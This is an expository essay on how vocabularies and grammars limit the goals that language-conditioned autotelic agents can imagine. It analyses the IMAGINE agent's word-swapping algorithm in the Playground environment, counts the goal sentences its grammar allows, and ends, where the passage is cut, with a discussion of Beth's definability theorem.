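# Goal spaces built from a grammar and a vocabulary, and how far they limit the goals an agent can imagine

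## Goals stated in language, and what it would mean for the language to limit them

An autotelic agent is a learning program that sets its own goals and trains itself to reach them. Some autotelic agents state their goals as sentences, such as "grasp the red cup", and make up new goals by recombining words they already have. Somebody else supplies the words and the rules for combining them, so the question is how far these limit the goals the agent can come up with.

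Agents of this sort grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and takes an action. A reward function scores the outcome, and training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that picks an action for each state) to increase the total reward over time. Usually an engineer writes one reward function for one task, such as a point for each chess game won. Multi-goal reinforcement learning allows many reward functions, but the engineer still writes them and assigns the goals. Autotelic agents choose their own goals. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) argues that if a skill is a goal together with a policy for reaching it, an agent must be able to invent goals, and reward functions to go with them, to keep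 adding skills. The term "autotelic" is still used in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which describes autotelic methods as ones that let agents generate, select and practise their own goals, and in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which applies it to agents built on large language models. These agents can write out whole goals in ordinary prose.

Some agents said to set their own goals choose freely, but only among goals an engineer has defined. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, lists four things an agent might learn: how to represent goals, which goals are valid, which one to pursue now, and how to measure success. The survey calls an agent autotelic if it chooses which goal to pursue. In the simplest such agents, the engineer supplies the other three. The question about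 language is whether it limits the set of goals the agent can choose from.

### What a goal consists of

The same survey starts from a definition by the psychologists Elliot and Fryer, for whom a goal is a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. For a learning program, the survey turns this into a pair:

g = (z_g, R_g)

A goal here consists of a compact description, z_g, and a reward function, R_g. A neural network can take z_g as input, and R_g measures progress towards the goal and determines when the agent has satisfied the description.

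A goal needs both a description and a reward function. Suppose an agent has the sentence "grasp the red cup" but no reward function. Its policy can take the sentence as input, but the agent gets no reward for closing its gripper on the cup, so training won't favour grasping cups over table legs. Now suppose it has a hundred reward functions and no descriptions. It could learn to maximise any one of them, but a single policy for all hundred needs an input that identifies the current one, and the description is that input. Pairing a description with a reward function also determines what the words mean in practice. If the agent is rewarded for merely touching the cup, its goal is to touch the cup, whatever verb the sentence contains.

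When goals are stated in language, the reward function is usually a classifier that takes a state of the world and a sentence, and returns 1 if the state satisfies the sentence and 0 otherwise. An engineer can write this classifier by hand, or the agent can learn it from examples. If the agent learns it, nobody has specified in advance which states satisfy a sentence.

The *goal space* is the set of goals an agent can set itself. For a robot that can only aim for points on a table top, the goal space is the table top. The *vocabulary* is the words available for stating goals, such as "grasp", "put", "red", "green" and "cup". The *grammar* is the set of rules that determine which sequences of words count as goal sentences. A grammar that requires a verb, then a colour, then a noun admits "grasp red cup" and excludes "cup red grasp".

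The fourth, *compositional generalization*, is the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. In an example from the 2022 paper by Colas and colleagues, an agent that has practised grasping blue objects and putting green objects on the table shows it if it can grasp a green object without further training. Many papers call this systematic generalization. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) defines it as the ability to recombine learned parts and rules into new compositions, and separates it from productivity, which concerns expressions longer than any met so far. The best-known illustration, from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), is that a person who learns an invented verb, "dax", at once understands "dax twice".

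The difficult part is "correct handling". A few lines of code can put "twice" after "dax", but understanding the result is harder. The linguistic principle of compositionality does not guarantee that a given neural network will interpret "dax twice" correctly, because it is a claim about languages. In the traditional version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. The world does not always follow the grammar either. "Feeding a cat" and "feeding a plant" differ by one word, and both activities involve bringing supplies, but Colas and colleagues point out that they are not strict transpositions of each other. It is also not always clear what counts as a *new* combination. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*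 (2025) notes that whether a test case lies inside or outside the training distribution depends on which aspects of the distribution one looks at.

### Goal spaces before language

Researchers began stating learning agents' goals in sentences fairly late. In the simplest alternative, the engineer lists N objectives and writes a reward function for each, and the agent's goal description is a marker for the objective it is currently pursuing. The agent will never aim for anything outside that list. In an example from the survey, agents are rewarded for reaching guitars or keys, depending on which objective is active.

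Coordinates give more room. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick things up. A goal in their set-up is a point g in three-dimensional space, and the arm reaches it when the object lies within a fixed tolerance ε of that point:

f_g(s) = 1 if |g − s_object| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

where s_object is the position of the object in state s. This goal space contains infinitely many goals, and every one of them is about where the object is. The arm cannot aim to turn the box upside down, because orientation is not among the coordinates. A goal space can be infinite and still very narrow.

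An agent with a hand-made goal space can also go beyond what it has already done, but only along axes that the engineer picked. Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, explain why picking coordinates at random works as well as it does. Random targets, including impossible ones, often fall outside the convex hull of the outcomes discovered so far (the smallest convex region that contains them all). When the agent tries to reach such a target, it varies what it already knows how to do, and the variations expand the region.

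Péré and colleagues wanted to remove the engineer from that step. To their knowledge, every earlier system of this family had a goal space designed by hand. Theirs works in two stages. First the learner passively watches objects move, as raw pixels, and an algorithm compresses the images into points in a space of far fewer dimensions, called a latent space, along with an estimate of where in that space the observations tend to fall. Then the agent draws points from this estimate and treats them as target outcomes. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, built something similar for robots that see through a camera. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and to reconstruct them, on pictures the robot has gathered while exploring. To "imagine" a goal is to sample a point z_g from the latent space, and the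 reward is the negative distance between that point and the encoding z of what the camera currently sees:

r = −‖z − z_g‖

In a learned goal space, the axes depend on the states used to train the model rather than on an engineer's choice. This also limits the goals, because a model fitted to past images mostly generates similar ones. The survey by Colas and colleagues argues that whether the goal space is predefined, a store of past states or a generative model trained on them, the agent can only sample goals inside the convex hull of those it has already encountered, which drastically limits the discovery of new behaviour. That seems about right for learned spaces but too sweeping for hand-made ones, given what Péré and colleagues observe about random coordinates. Even goals close to past experience may be infeasible. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) points out that sampling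 in the manner of Nair and colleagues assumes the agent can reach every encoded state from any starting point, so some sampled goals are unreachable or physically implausible.

### The question

Language looked like a solution because words are easy to rearrange. A program can turn "a dog on a red sofa" into "a dog on a green sofa" by changing one word, whereas making the same change in a picture means altering thousands of pixels and getting the shadows right. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an agent that uses this property of language to recombine the words of goals it knows into goals it has not come across. The paper describes these new goals as outside the distribution of known effects.

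But a designer who chooses the vocabulary and grammar also determines, in the mathematical sense, which strings of words are goal sentences. The agent can't add to that set unless it can acquire new words or rules. On this view, a goal language is a longer list of predefined goals, and the agent still chooses from that list.

The designer of a goal language fixes the goals in the sense of setting their limits, but doesn't have to decide on each one. Lake and Baroni's test language, a set of simple navigation commands, has a vocabulary of 13 words and a grammar without recursion (no rule can apply inside its own output). It yields 20,910 commands, among them "jump around left after jump twice". Someone who writes such rules determines every command without having considered more than a few, and may be surprised by one.

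This puzzle applies to current work as well as to old toy systems. According to *From Language to Drives* (2026), most work in developmental robotics, which builds robots that learn somewhat as children do, still assumes that the designer hard-codes the robot's high-level purposes or provides them in structured form. A designer who provides them as a grammar and a word list will want to know which goals these rule out.

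### Sentence, judgement and behaviour

"Limit" can mean at least three things here, and a household robot can illustrate the differences. Suppose its vocabulary is "water", "wipe", "the", "plant", "table" and "twice", and its grammar requires a verb, then "the", then a noun, with "twice" as an optional ending. This allows eight sentences, of which the owner has only ever used two, "water the plant" and "wipe the table".

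At the level of the *sentence*, the vocabulary and grammar limit which goals the robot can state. It can recombine words to form "wipe the plant", which is sensible if the leaves are dusty, and "water the table", which is not. It cannot state "fix the tap" or "water the plant before noon" unless the vocabulary or grammar changes.

*Judgement* concerns what the robot counts as success. Suppose it has learned its reward function from camera images that the owner labelled. It may have learned that wet soil means a watered plant, in which case rain through an open window would also satisfy the goal. It may also accept a plastic fern with drops of water on it. The owner put neither case into the language, and the grammar doesn't affect either. The grammar can also allow goals that the reward function cannot judge. "Water the plant twice" is a valid sentence, but a classifier given a single image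 of wet soil cannot tell two waterings from one. The same limit applies in all the work that the survey by Colas and colleagues reviews. The reward function there must be able to assess a goal from a single state, so goals like "jump twice" are possible only if the designer adds some record of the past to that state.

*Behaviour* is what the robot actually does. To water the plant, it might carry a can from the kitchen, tip a vase over the pot, or drag the pot under a dripping tap. Its language has no sentence for any of these actions, for the puddle left on the floor, or for any skill at moving heavy objects that it gains from dragging the pot. Conversely, the robot may be able to state the goal and judge correctly whether it has been met, but still fail every time because the plant hangs out of reach from the ceiling.

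The survey offers some support for separating judgement from behaviour. In its account, a goal gets part of its meaning from the reward function, which defines what the world looks like once the agent has reached the goal, and part from the policy, which defines what the agent must do to reach it.

A little notation shows how loosely the levels are tied together. Write L for the set of goal sentences and R(s, ℓ) for the classifier's verdict, 1 or 0, on state s and sentence ℓ. Each sentence then has a success set, the states that the classifier accepts for it:

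S_ℓ = { s : R(s, ℓ) = 1 }

A finite L limits the agent to at most |L| different success sets at any one time, which is eight for the household robot. There may well be fewer. If the classifier treats every sentence with "twice" like the same sentence without it, the eight sentences share four success sets. But each set can contain infinitely many states, most of which the designer never pictured. And if the robot is still learning R, the sets can change while L stays the same.

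A goal also doesn't fully determine the effects of the agent's policy, because many courses of action can end in the same success set but have different side effects. For example, a robot without the word "floor" can never make a clean floor its goal, but it may still leave the floor cleaner by catching the crumbs when it wipes the table.

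## How IMAGINE forms a new goal by swapping words

The IMAGINE agent does not have access to the grammar its designers wrote. It starts with no sentences and collects them from a program that describes what it has just done. It then uses similarities between these sentences to decide which words can replace each other. The resulting sentence patterns are looser than the designers' grammar, so the agent can form goals that the grammar excludes.

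### Playground and the social partner

Colas and colleagues built IMAGINE for Playground, a simulated flat square in which the agent is a small disc with a gripper. At each step the agent outputs three numbers, two to move across the square and one to open or close the gripper. To grasp an object, the agent must touch it and close the gripper while holding nothing else.

Every scene contains three objects, drawn from 32 types: ten animals (including "human"), ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies, water and food. Each object is red, green or blue, and its exact shade, size and starting position vary from scene to scene. The goals use three verbs. "Go" means moving to some area of the square, "grasp" means holding an object, and "grow" means making an object bigger by bringing it a supply. Animals grow with food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows.

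The agent's input is a list of numbers, not a camera image. The list gives each object's position, colour, size and type, whether the agent is holding it, and how much all of this has changed since the episode (one attempt at a goal) began. The changes are included for the word "grow", because the agent can't tell from an object's current size whether it has grown. The list doesn't mark a dog as an animal, so the agent has to learn from sentences which objects the words "animal" and "furniture" cover.

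The social partner is a hard-coded program that acts as a parent. Before each episode, the agent tells the partner its chosen goal, and the partner arranges a scene in which that goal makes sense. For "grasp red cat", it includes a red cat. For a goal that begins with "grow", it also adds a supply, such as water. Random objects fill the remaining places. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Vygotskian Autotelic AI* that the partner does this even for goals the agent has made up. The agent therefore gets more help than the phrase "sets its own goals" suggests. After imagining "grow green tree", for example, it finds a green tree and water in the scene, a combination that would seldom occur at random. In *Language-Goal Imagination to Foster Creative Exploration in Deep RL*, Karch, Lair and colleagues (2020) compare this arrangement to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal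 development, the range of tasks a child can manage with an adult's support.

After the episode, the partner describes the final state in true sentences, such as "you grasp red door". The agent deletes "you" and stores "grasp red door" as a goal it can pursue later. In the standard set-up, the partner is present after every episode, makes no mistakes, and gives every true description except the withheld ones, which include every sentence about growing a plant.

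Because the list is otherwise complete, the agent can also learn from missing descriptions. If it has stored "grasp red door" and the partner does not mention it, the agent records the final state as a failure for that goal. One episode therefore yields examples of success and failure for many goals, whatever the agent was attempting. The agent records these failures only for sentences the partner has used before. If it grows a tree and the partner, who has never described this, says nothing, the agent does not record a failure to grow a tree.

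### The grammar

Colas and colleagues print the grammar that generates the partner's descriptions. In slightly simplified notation, it has five patterns:

- go + zone
- grasp + (colour or "any") + (object type or category)
- grasp + any + colour + thing
- grow + (colour or "any") + (type of animal or plant, or "animal", "plant", "living_thing")
- grow + any + colour + thing

The zones are "center", the four sides and the four corners, such as "bottom left". Colas and colleagues count 256 achievable goals that the grammar can generate.

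These rules contain facts about Playground as well as word order. The "grow" pattern excludes furniture because furniture cannot grow there. The printed rules therefore do not produce "Grow red lamp", although it is well formed by the standards of the other patterns and Colas and colleagues call it syntactically valid but unachievable. An agent given this grammar could never have tried to grow a lamp, but IMAGINE's agent does try, because it forms new goals using only its partner's sentences.

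### Finding words that can replace each other

The imagination algorithm works on these stored sentences without any information about what they mean. It keeps a list of word classes and a list of templates, which are ordinary sentences that it will later alter.

The algorithm takes the known sentences one at a time and compares each with the templates collected so far, using edit distance, the number of words that must be changed to turn one sentence into the other. If a sentence is at least two words away from every template, it becomes a new template. If it differs from a template in exactly one word, the algorithm treats the two differing words as equivalent. If either word already belongs to a class, the algorithm adds the other word to that class. Otherwise, it puts both in a new class.

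After going through all the known sentences, the algorithm processes the templates. It replaces one word at a time with each other word in the same class and discards any sentence the agent already has. The remaining sentences are the imagined goals. The agent repeats this procedure as new descriptions come in, and if the partner later utters an imagined sentence, that sentence moves to the known set.

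Five sentences are enough to produce one useful goal, one impossible goal and one malformed string. All five are descriptions that the social partner can give. Suppose the agent has collected them in this order:

| Known sentence | Comparison with the templates so far | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| grasp red lamp | there are none yet | becomes a template |
| grasp green tree | two words away from "grasp red lamp" | becomes a template |
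| grasp any blue thing | at least two words away from both | becomes a template |
| grow any blue thing | differs from "grasp any blue thing" only in the verb | "grasp" and "grow" form a class |
| grasp any lamp | differs from "grasp red lamp" only in the middle word | "red" and "any" form a class |

The algorithm now has three templates and two classes, and it can make five substitutions:

| Template | Swap | Result | What becomes of it |
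|---|---|---|---|
| grasp green tree | grasp → grow | grow green tree | new goal, achievable |
| grasp red lamp | grasp → grow | grow red lamp | new goal, impossible in Playground |
| grasp red lamp | red → any | grasp any lamp | already known, so discarded |
| grasp any blue thing | grasp → grow | grow any blue thing | already known, so discarded |
| grasp any blue thing | any → red | grasp red blue thing | new string, malformed |

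Once "grasp" and "grow" share a class, the algorithm can produce both "grow green tree" and "grow red lamp". It will put "grow" in front of anything the agent has grasped, and it has no information that trees grow and lamps don't. In a full run, it can also reach "grow red lamp" by swapping nouns. "Grasp red lion" and "grasp red lamp" differ only in the noun, so the algorithm puts "lion" and "lamp" in one class, then uses the template "grow red lion" to produce "grow red lamp".

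Making the classes stricter, so that two nouns count as interchangeable after "grow" only if the partner has used both of them after "grow", would rule out the goal of growing a lamp. It would also rule out growing a tree, because the partner never describes the growing of any plant. The agent reaches "grow green tree" only by applying to "grow" what it has heard about another verb, and the same step leads it to form goals about growing furniture.

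"Grasp red blue thing" has a different cause. The grammar allows "any" in two positions. In "grasp any lamp" it takes the place of a colour, so "red" can replace it, but in "grasp any blue thing" it comes before a colour, so "red" can't. The algorithm assigns a class to the word rather than to the position, so it wrongly applies a swap that works in three-word sentences to a four-word one. "Go bottom top", another malformed string on Colas and colleagues' list, probably has a similar origin, since "top" can replace "left" in "go left" but not in "go bottom left".

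The order of the sentences also matters a little. If the agent had heard "grasp any lamp" before "grasp red lamp", "grasp any lamp" would have become the template, and the impossible goal would have been "grow any lamp". And because the algorithm changes only one word at a time, it doesn't produce every combination its classes permit. If the partner adds "grasp green lion" to the five sentences, "lion" and "tree" form a class, but "grow green lion" does not appear because it is two words away from "grasp green tree". The missing combinations appear as the agent hears more sentences, because each verb then has its own templates for the different colours.

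### How a new sentence gets a meaning

After the agent forms the goal "grow green tree", it still has to judge when a tree has grown, and the social partner will never give it an example of one growing.

The agent learns this judgement with two neural networks, which it trains together on the partner's descriptions. One is a language encoder, which reads a sentence word by word and turns it into a list of 100 numbers, g. The other is the reward function. In words, it looks at each object in turn, estimates whether that object meets the description, and returns 1 if at least one of them does. For a scene with three objects:

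R(s, g) = OR( N(s₁ ⊙ α), N(s₂ ⊙ α), N(s₃ ⊙ α) )

sᵢ contains everything the agent perceives about object i and about its own body, including how both have changed since the start of the episode. α is a list of weights between 0 and 1, one for each feature in sᵢ, which a small network computes from g. ⊙ multiplies each feature by its weight, so α determines which features count for this sentence. N is a single network, used for all three objects, that outputs the probability that the object satisfies the goal. OR gives 1 if any of the probabilities exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

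Suppose a scene contains a green tree, some water and a red sofa, and the agent has carried the water to the tree. The sentence "grow green tree" should produce weights that emphasise an object's change in size, its colour and its type. If N then gives 0.9 for the tree, 0.1 for the water and 0.05 for the sofa, the reward is 1. N's training included no examples of a growing tree, but it learned about growth from examples with animals and about green trees from examples of the agent grasping them.

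Colas and colleagues looked at the weights in one trained agent and found that, roughly, the weights for "go top" selected the agent's own position and those for "grow" sentences selected the change in the object's size. A sentence about dogs instead suppressed the "dog" feature and let the other types through, so a value near zero meant that the object was a dog. This is only one agent, but it helps explain how a sentence can have a usable meaning the first time the agent forms it. If each word has its own effect on the weights, a new sentence combines the effects of its words.

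Sharing N across objects greatly improves the reward function. In a separate test, Colas and colleagues trained this reward function and a "flat" one, which takes in the whole scene at once, on 50,000 recorded episodes with their descriptions. They scored both with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier accepts states it should reject or rejects states it should accept. On goals the partner describes, the object-by-object design scored 0.98 and the flat one 0.60. On withheld goals, the scores were 0.64 and 0.22. A flat network has to learn what a growing tree looks like separately for each place in its input where the tree might appear, whereas N learns it once.

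The average score of 0.64 is still well below 0.98, and scores varied widely (±0.22). Some of the shortfall must come from withheld goals that contain "flower", a word that never appears in the partner's sentences. Even so, the agent often gives a new sentence only approximately the meaning an English speaker would.

The design also limits what the agent can judge, whatever the vocabulary. Each sᵢ describes one object, and N never receives two objects together. If the designers had added "left of" to the grammar, the agent could have formed "grasp any cat left of door", but this reward function could not have determined whether the cat was left of the door, because the cat's features don't include the door's position. Colas and colleagues list goals of this kind as future work.

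The reward function also produces an output for malformed goals. Given "grasp red blue thing", it might accept red things, blue things, purple-looking things or nothing, and no correct answer is defined. IMAGINE doesn't filter out such goals, so the agent spends time on them. Colas and colleagues suggest training several reward functions and dropping the imagined goals on which their outputs differ, but they did not build this. It would probably remove "grasp red blue thing" but keep "grow red lamp", because the outputs could easily match on what a growing lamp would look like, even though lamps don't grow.

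### Practising without outside reward

When imagination is switched on, the agent picks a known goal half the time and an imagined goal the other half. Its policy emphasizes the relevant features of each object with the same kind of weights the reward function uses, then adds up the results for all the objects and converts the sum into a movement.

If the agent picks "grow green tree", the partner sets out the tree and the water, and the agent moves around until the episode ends. The partner describes only certain outcomes, perhaps "you grasp blue water", and does not mention the tree. The agent stores its movements and later replays them in training, when its own reward function determines which of them get a reward. If the tree grew and the reward function detects it, training makes the movements that led to the growth more likely.

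The agent also uses the hindsight replay of Andrychowicz and colleagues, in which it treats an old episode as if it had been pursuing a different goal, possibly an imagined one. For example, if the agent was trying to grasp the water and happened to drag it into the tree, it can use the episode to practice growing trees. Attempts at imagined goals can also help it learn known goals, because they may achieve something that the partner does describe.

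The agent receives no outside reward, but it does rely on a lot of outside information. The partner's labels for "grow red lion" and "grasp green tree" shaped the judgement that the agent now applies to "grow green tree". At first the agent brings plants food, which does not make them grow, as often as water. The reward function gives a reward only when the plant grows, so the policy gradually shifts towards water.

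For this to work, the agent needs a passable reward function before it starts to practise the goals it imagines. It updates that function every 1,200 episodes. In their main comparison, Colas and colleagues turned imagination on after either 6,000 or 48,000 episodes.

### Construction grammar, and the decision to start from nothing

The idea of swapping words comes from construction grammar, which holds that knowing a language means knowing constructions, or patterns that pair a form with a meaning. In the account Colas and colleagues give, citing the linguist Adele Goldberg, children first imitate whole patterns, then discover that certain words can fill the same place in a pattern, and later combine more abstract patterns. As evidence that young children substitute words this way, Colas and colleagues cite Michael Tomasello's research on early speech, including a 1993 paper with Raquel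 Olguin, which reports that children of 23 months have a grammatical category of noun.

IMAGINE uses only the middle part of this story. A construction joins a form to a meaning, whereas the swapping algorithm compares strings and leaves meaning entirely to the reward function. A child who hears "grow" used of kittens and tomatoes might hesitate to use it of lamps because of what it means. IMAGINE's agent has no such check when it forms a sentence. The 2021 account fairly describes the mechanism as "crudely inspired by usage-based linguistic theories".

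Colas and colleagues nevertheless expect the method to scale to more realistic language, and point out that Jacob Andreas had used similar recombination to generate extra training examples for language-processing systems. Their expectation seems optimistic for the algorithm as printed. Playground has three verbs and no sentence longer than four words, so two sentences that differ in one word usually have something in common. In ordinary English, "paint the fence" and "jump the fence" also differ in one word, and an agent that treated the two verbs as interchangeable would turn "paint the portrait" into "jump the portrait".

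A pretrained language model would have avoided most of these blunders. In their 2020 paper, Colas and colleagues mention GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. They say that using such a model "does not follow our developmental approach", though they would like to see how it interacted with goal imagination. Their developmental approach models how children acquire words and skills together, from their own activity and from what adults say about it. This is also why the partner gives descriptions instead of orders. Karch and colleagues argue that parents rarely give children a command followed by a reward, which is the usual method in machine learning.

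Swapping words also has a practical advantage. Karch and colleagues designed Playground to separate goal imagination from the problems of perception and full language understanding. A model trained on a large body of human text would already have contained the information that trees need water and that lamps do not grow. If it had produced "grow green tree", researchers could not have told whether the goal came from recombining the partner's sentences or from text about gardening. With IMAGINE, they can trace each imagined sentence to the descriptions that produced it and explain why some sentences never appear. For example, Playground contains flowers, which the agent can run into and pick up, but the partner never uses the word "flower", so swapping words cannot produce a goal that mentions one.

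## Counting what a vocabulary and a grammar allow and exclude

The social partner never uses the word "flower", which by a short calculation leaves the IMAGINE agent with eight fewer goal sentences. The same calculation gives the number of sentences in any goal language built from fixed patterns, and how that number changes when a word or a rule is added. The count doesn't determine what the agent can aim for, because a sentence without the word "flower" may still be about flowers.

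### Multiplying out the patterns

Suppose every goal sentence has n places to fill, and the words allowed in place i form a class Cᵢ. If the choice in one place doesn't restrict the choice in another, the number of sentences is the product of the class sizes:

N = |C₁| × |C₂| × … × |Cₙ|

A new word in one class increases the number of possible sentences by the product of the sizes of the other classes, since it can appear with every combination of words from those classes.

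In Playground, the pattern verb + modifier + noun allows 2 × 4 × 36 = 288 sentences if "flower" is left out. The vocabulary for this pattern has two verbs ("grasp" and "grow"), four modifiers ("red", "green", "blue" and "any") and 36 nouns, made up of 31 object types and the category words "living_thing", "animal", "plant", "furniture" and "supply". Including "flower" adds 2 × 4 = 8 sentences, such as "grasp any flower" and "grow red flower". Colas and colleagues list the same eight among the withheld goals.

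The 288 sentences include "grow blue sofa" and 55 others about growing furniture or supplies. The designers' grammar excludes all 56, because it lets "grow" combine with fewer nouns than "grasp". The product formula therefore works for each of the grammar's patterns separately but not for all of them together. Multiplying out the printed word lists, with "flower" back in, gives these subtotals, which the paper itself does not print:

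| Pattern | Calculation | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| go + zone | 9 | 9 |
| grasp + modifier + noun | 4 × 37 | 148 |
| grasp + any + colour + thing | 3 | 3 |
| grow + modifier + noun | 4 × 23 | 92 |
| grow + any + colour + thing | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 255 |

Colas and colleagues give the total as 256. The printed rules may leave out a goal, or someone may have miscounted. The difference doesn't affect anything below.

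The number of sentences a new word adds to this grammar depends heavily on the word's class. A new plant name such as "fern" would add eight, and a new piece of furniture only four, because the grammar doesn't allow furniture after "grow". A fourth colour would add 62, because it could modify 37 nouns after "grasp" and 23 after "grow", and would also fit both patterns that end in "thing". A new verb that took the same objects as "grasp" would add 151.

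These are counts of sentences, and two sentences can express the same goal. Only animals and plants grow in Playground, so "grow any red thing" and "grow red living_thing" are true in exactly the same situations. The same holds for blue and green, so an agent that judged every sentence correctly would have at most 252 different success sets. Adding "seize" as a synonym for "grasp" would give the language 151 more sentences without adding any new goals.

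Two reviewers of the paper by Colas and colleagues thought 256 was a small number, and one asked how many utterances were possible in total, sensible or not. The reply was about 9 million, given without a calculation, but the order of magnitude is right. The grammar uses 50 different words, which can form 50⁴ = 6.25 million strings of four. The figure of 9 million may come from counting two-word zones such as "top left" as single units and adding the "you" that begins the partner's descriptions, which raises the vocabulary to 55 and the number of strings to 9.15 million.

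By that count, the grammar accepts about one string in 35,000. Nearly all the rejected strings are nonsense like "sofa sofa red go", which expresses no goal, so the ratio overstates how much the grammar restricts goals. The designers deliberately kept the set small, at 256, to control the complexity of the environment and study generalization carefully.

### Joining goals with "and" and "then"

A designer can enlarge such a language enormously without adding any nouns or verbs. Suppose the word "then" may join goals into a sequence, as in "grasp red cat then go top". With B basic goals, the number of sequences of up to k goals is

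B + B² + … + Bᵏ

For B = 255, this is 65,280 when k is 2 and 16,646,655 when k is 3. The agent's goals still refer to the same objects and actions, but they can now specify an order.

"And" adds fewer goals, because neither reordering the parts nor repeating one changes the goal. The 255 basic goals form 32,385 pairs. Many of these are impossible. For example, the agent can never satisfy "grasp red cat and grasp blue door", because it can hold only one object at a time.

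The limit k disappears if the grammar is recursive. Two rules are enough:

- a goal may be a basic goal
- a goal may be a basic goal, followed by "then", followed by a goal

The second rule has "a goal" on both sides, so it can apply again to its own output, and there is no longest sequence. The set of sentences is therefore infinite, although the vocabulary has grown by only one word. Formal logics have infinitely many formulas for the same reason. In the grammar for propositional logic at the start of *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter, 2025), "not" can precede any formula and "and" or "or" can join any two, including formulas that already contain these words.

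An infinite set of sentences can express only finitely many goals. Suppose there are n basic conditions, each either true or false of the final state, and the grammar allows unlimited use of "and", "or" and "not". The conditions have 2ⁿ possible combinations of truth values. Each goal is defined by which of these combinations satisfy it, so there are at most 2^(2ⁿ) different goals. One condition p gives four goals: p, not p, a goal that every state satisfies and a goal that no state satisfies. Two conditions give 16, and every longer sentence built from them is equivalent to one of those 16.

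Sequences differ in this respect, because "go top then go left then go top" describes a goal that no shorter sentence can describe. As with "water the plant twice", the agent can tell whether it has reached such a goal only if it keeps a record of what it has done.

### What an infinite language can still leave out

However many times Playground's designers applied "then", they would never produce a goal about an object's weight.

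Much more powerful languages have gaps too. First-order logic is the standard formal language with "and", "or", "not", and "every" and "some" ranging over objects. It has infinitely many formulas, but *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) lists several simple properties that none of them expresses. One is that a network of one-way streets lets you drive from any point to any other, and another is that the number of objects is finite. Even among finite worlds, no first-order sentence without additional vocabulary is true in exactly those with an even number of objects. A sentence can state that there are exactly two objects, or exactly four, but evenness would require "two or four or six" and so on without end.

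If a scene never holds more than three objects, though, "none or exactly two" expresses "an even number". Such gaps matter when the world can be any size, but they are mostly harmless in a small simulated square.

A more general argument shows that any goal language with a finite vocabulary omits almost all possible goals if there are infinitely many states, as there are when positions vary continuously. The language's sentences can go into one numbered list, the shortest first and sentences of equal length in alphabetical order, with success sets S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on. Each number can also be matched with a different state, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. A set that contains s₁ exactly when S₁ does not, s₂ exactly when S₂ does not, and so on, differs from every success set in at least one state, so no sentence in the language has it as its success set. This is a version of Georg Cantor's argument,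 which also shows that the omitted sets vastly outnumber the listed ones.

Nearly all the omitted sets are arbitrary collections of states that nobody would want to reach, so their omission is a weak objection to goal languages. A designer cares whether the language omits a *particular* goal, and the number of sentences gives little information about that.

### Wider terms

When the agent grasps a red flower, seven sentences of the printed grammar are true:

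- grasp red flower, grasp any flower
- grasp red plant, grasp any plant
- grasp red living_thing, grasp any living_thing
- grasp any red thing

Withholding "flower" removes only the first of the six descriptions. The partner can still give the other five, and the agent can adopt each as a goal. If it sets out to "grasp any plant" and picks up a flower, it succeeds. The partner also withholds "grow any plant", but the agent can form that goal by swapping words, and a growing flower satisfies it.

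Every state that satisfies "grow any flower" also satisfies "grow any plant", but the reverse is not true. An agent without the word "flower" cannot set a goal that requires a flower when a cactus is also available. Growing a flower can still satisfy its goals, and if the only plant in a scene is a flower, the missing word doesn't change what counts as success there.

Wider terms may even undermine the withholding of plant growth in general. The list of withheld goals includes "grow any plant" and "grow any living_thing", but not "grow any red thing", which is true of a red tree that has just grown. If the partner follows the printed rules, it should therefore describe the event that way, without mentioning a plant. Colas and colleagues write that agents "are never told they could grow plants", which is literally correct, but the partner's description could still give an agent a hint.

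Removing flowers from the object goals altogether would mean deleting "plant", "living_thing" and "thing" as well. This would eliminate 30 of the 255 sentences, though only eight of those 30 contain "flower". For example, the agent would lose "grow any blue thing", which it could otherwise satisfy with a blue lion.

### Definitions from the remaining words

A richer grammar would let the agent single out flowers without the word. Playground has exactly ten types of plant. If goals could contain "and" and "not", the agent could describe a flower as:

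a plant, and not a cactus, carnivorous, tree, bush, grass, algae, tea, rose or bonsai

Colas and colleagues consider the same reasoning from the opposite direction. An agent that meets the unfamiliar goal "grasp any flower" would have to work out that an object must be a flower because it is none of the things the agent can name. They call this "complement reasoning". The IMAGINE agent cannot form the description above as a goal, because its grammar has no "not" and no sentence longer than four words.

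The description also depends on what Playground contains. If the designers added ferns to the square and gave the agent no word for them, the phrase would cover ferns too. Whether the remaining words can replace a missing one therefore depends on the words and on what is true of the world. Logicians write down what is true of the world as a set of statements called a theory.

Beth's definability theorem, which the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved in 1953, states when a replacement exists. It connects two ideas:

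- A theory *implicitly* defines a word if the remaining words settle what it applies to. Any two worlds that fit the theory, contain the same objects and agree on all the remaining words must also agree on this one.
- A theory *explicitly* defines a word if some formula that uses only the remaining words applies to exactly the same objects.

An explicit definition of a word settles what the word applies to. Beth proved the converse for theories in first-order logic: if the remaining words settle what a word applies to, a formula built from them defines it. Van Benthem (2026) explains in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* that Beth reached the theorem by reflecting on a method Alessandro Padoa had used in the foundations of geometry to show that a word could not be defined. Padoa's method is to find two worlds that fit the theory and agree on what all the remaining words apply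 to, but differ on the word in question.

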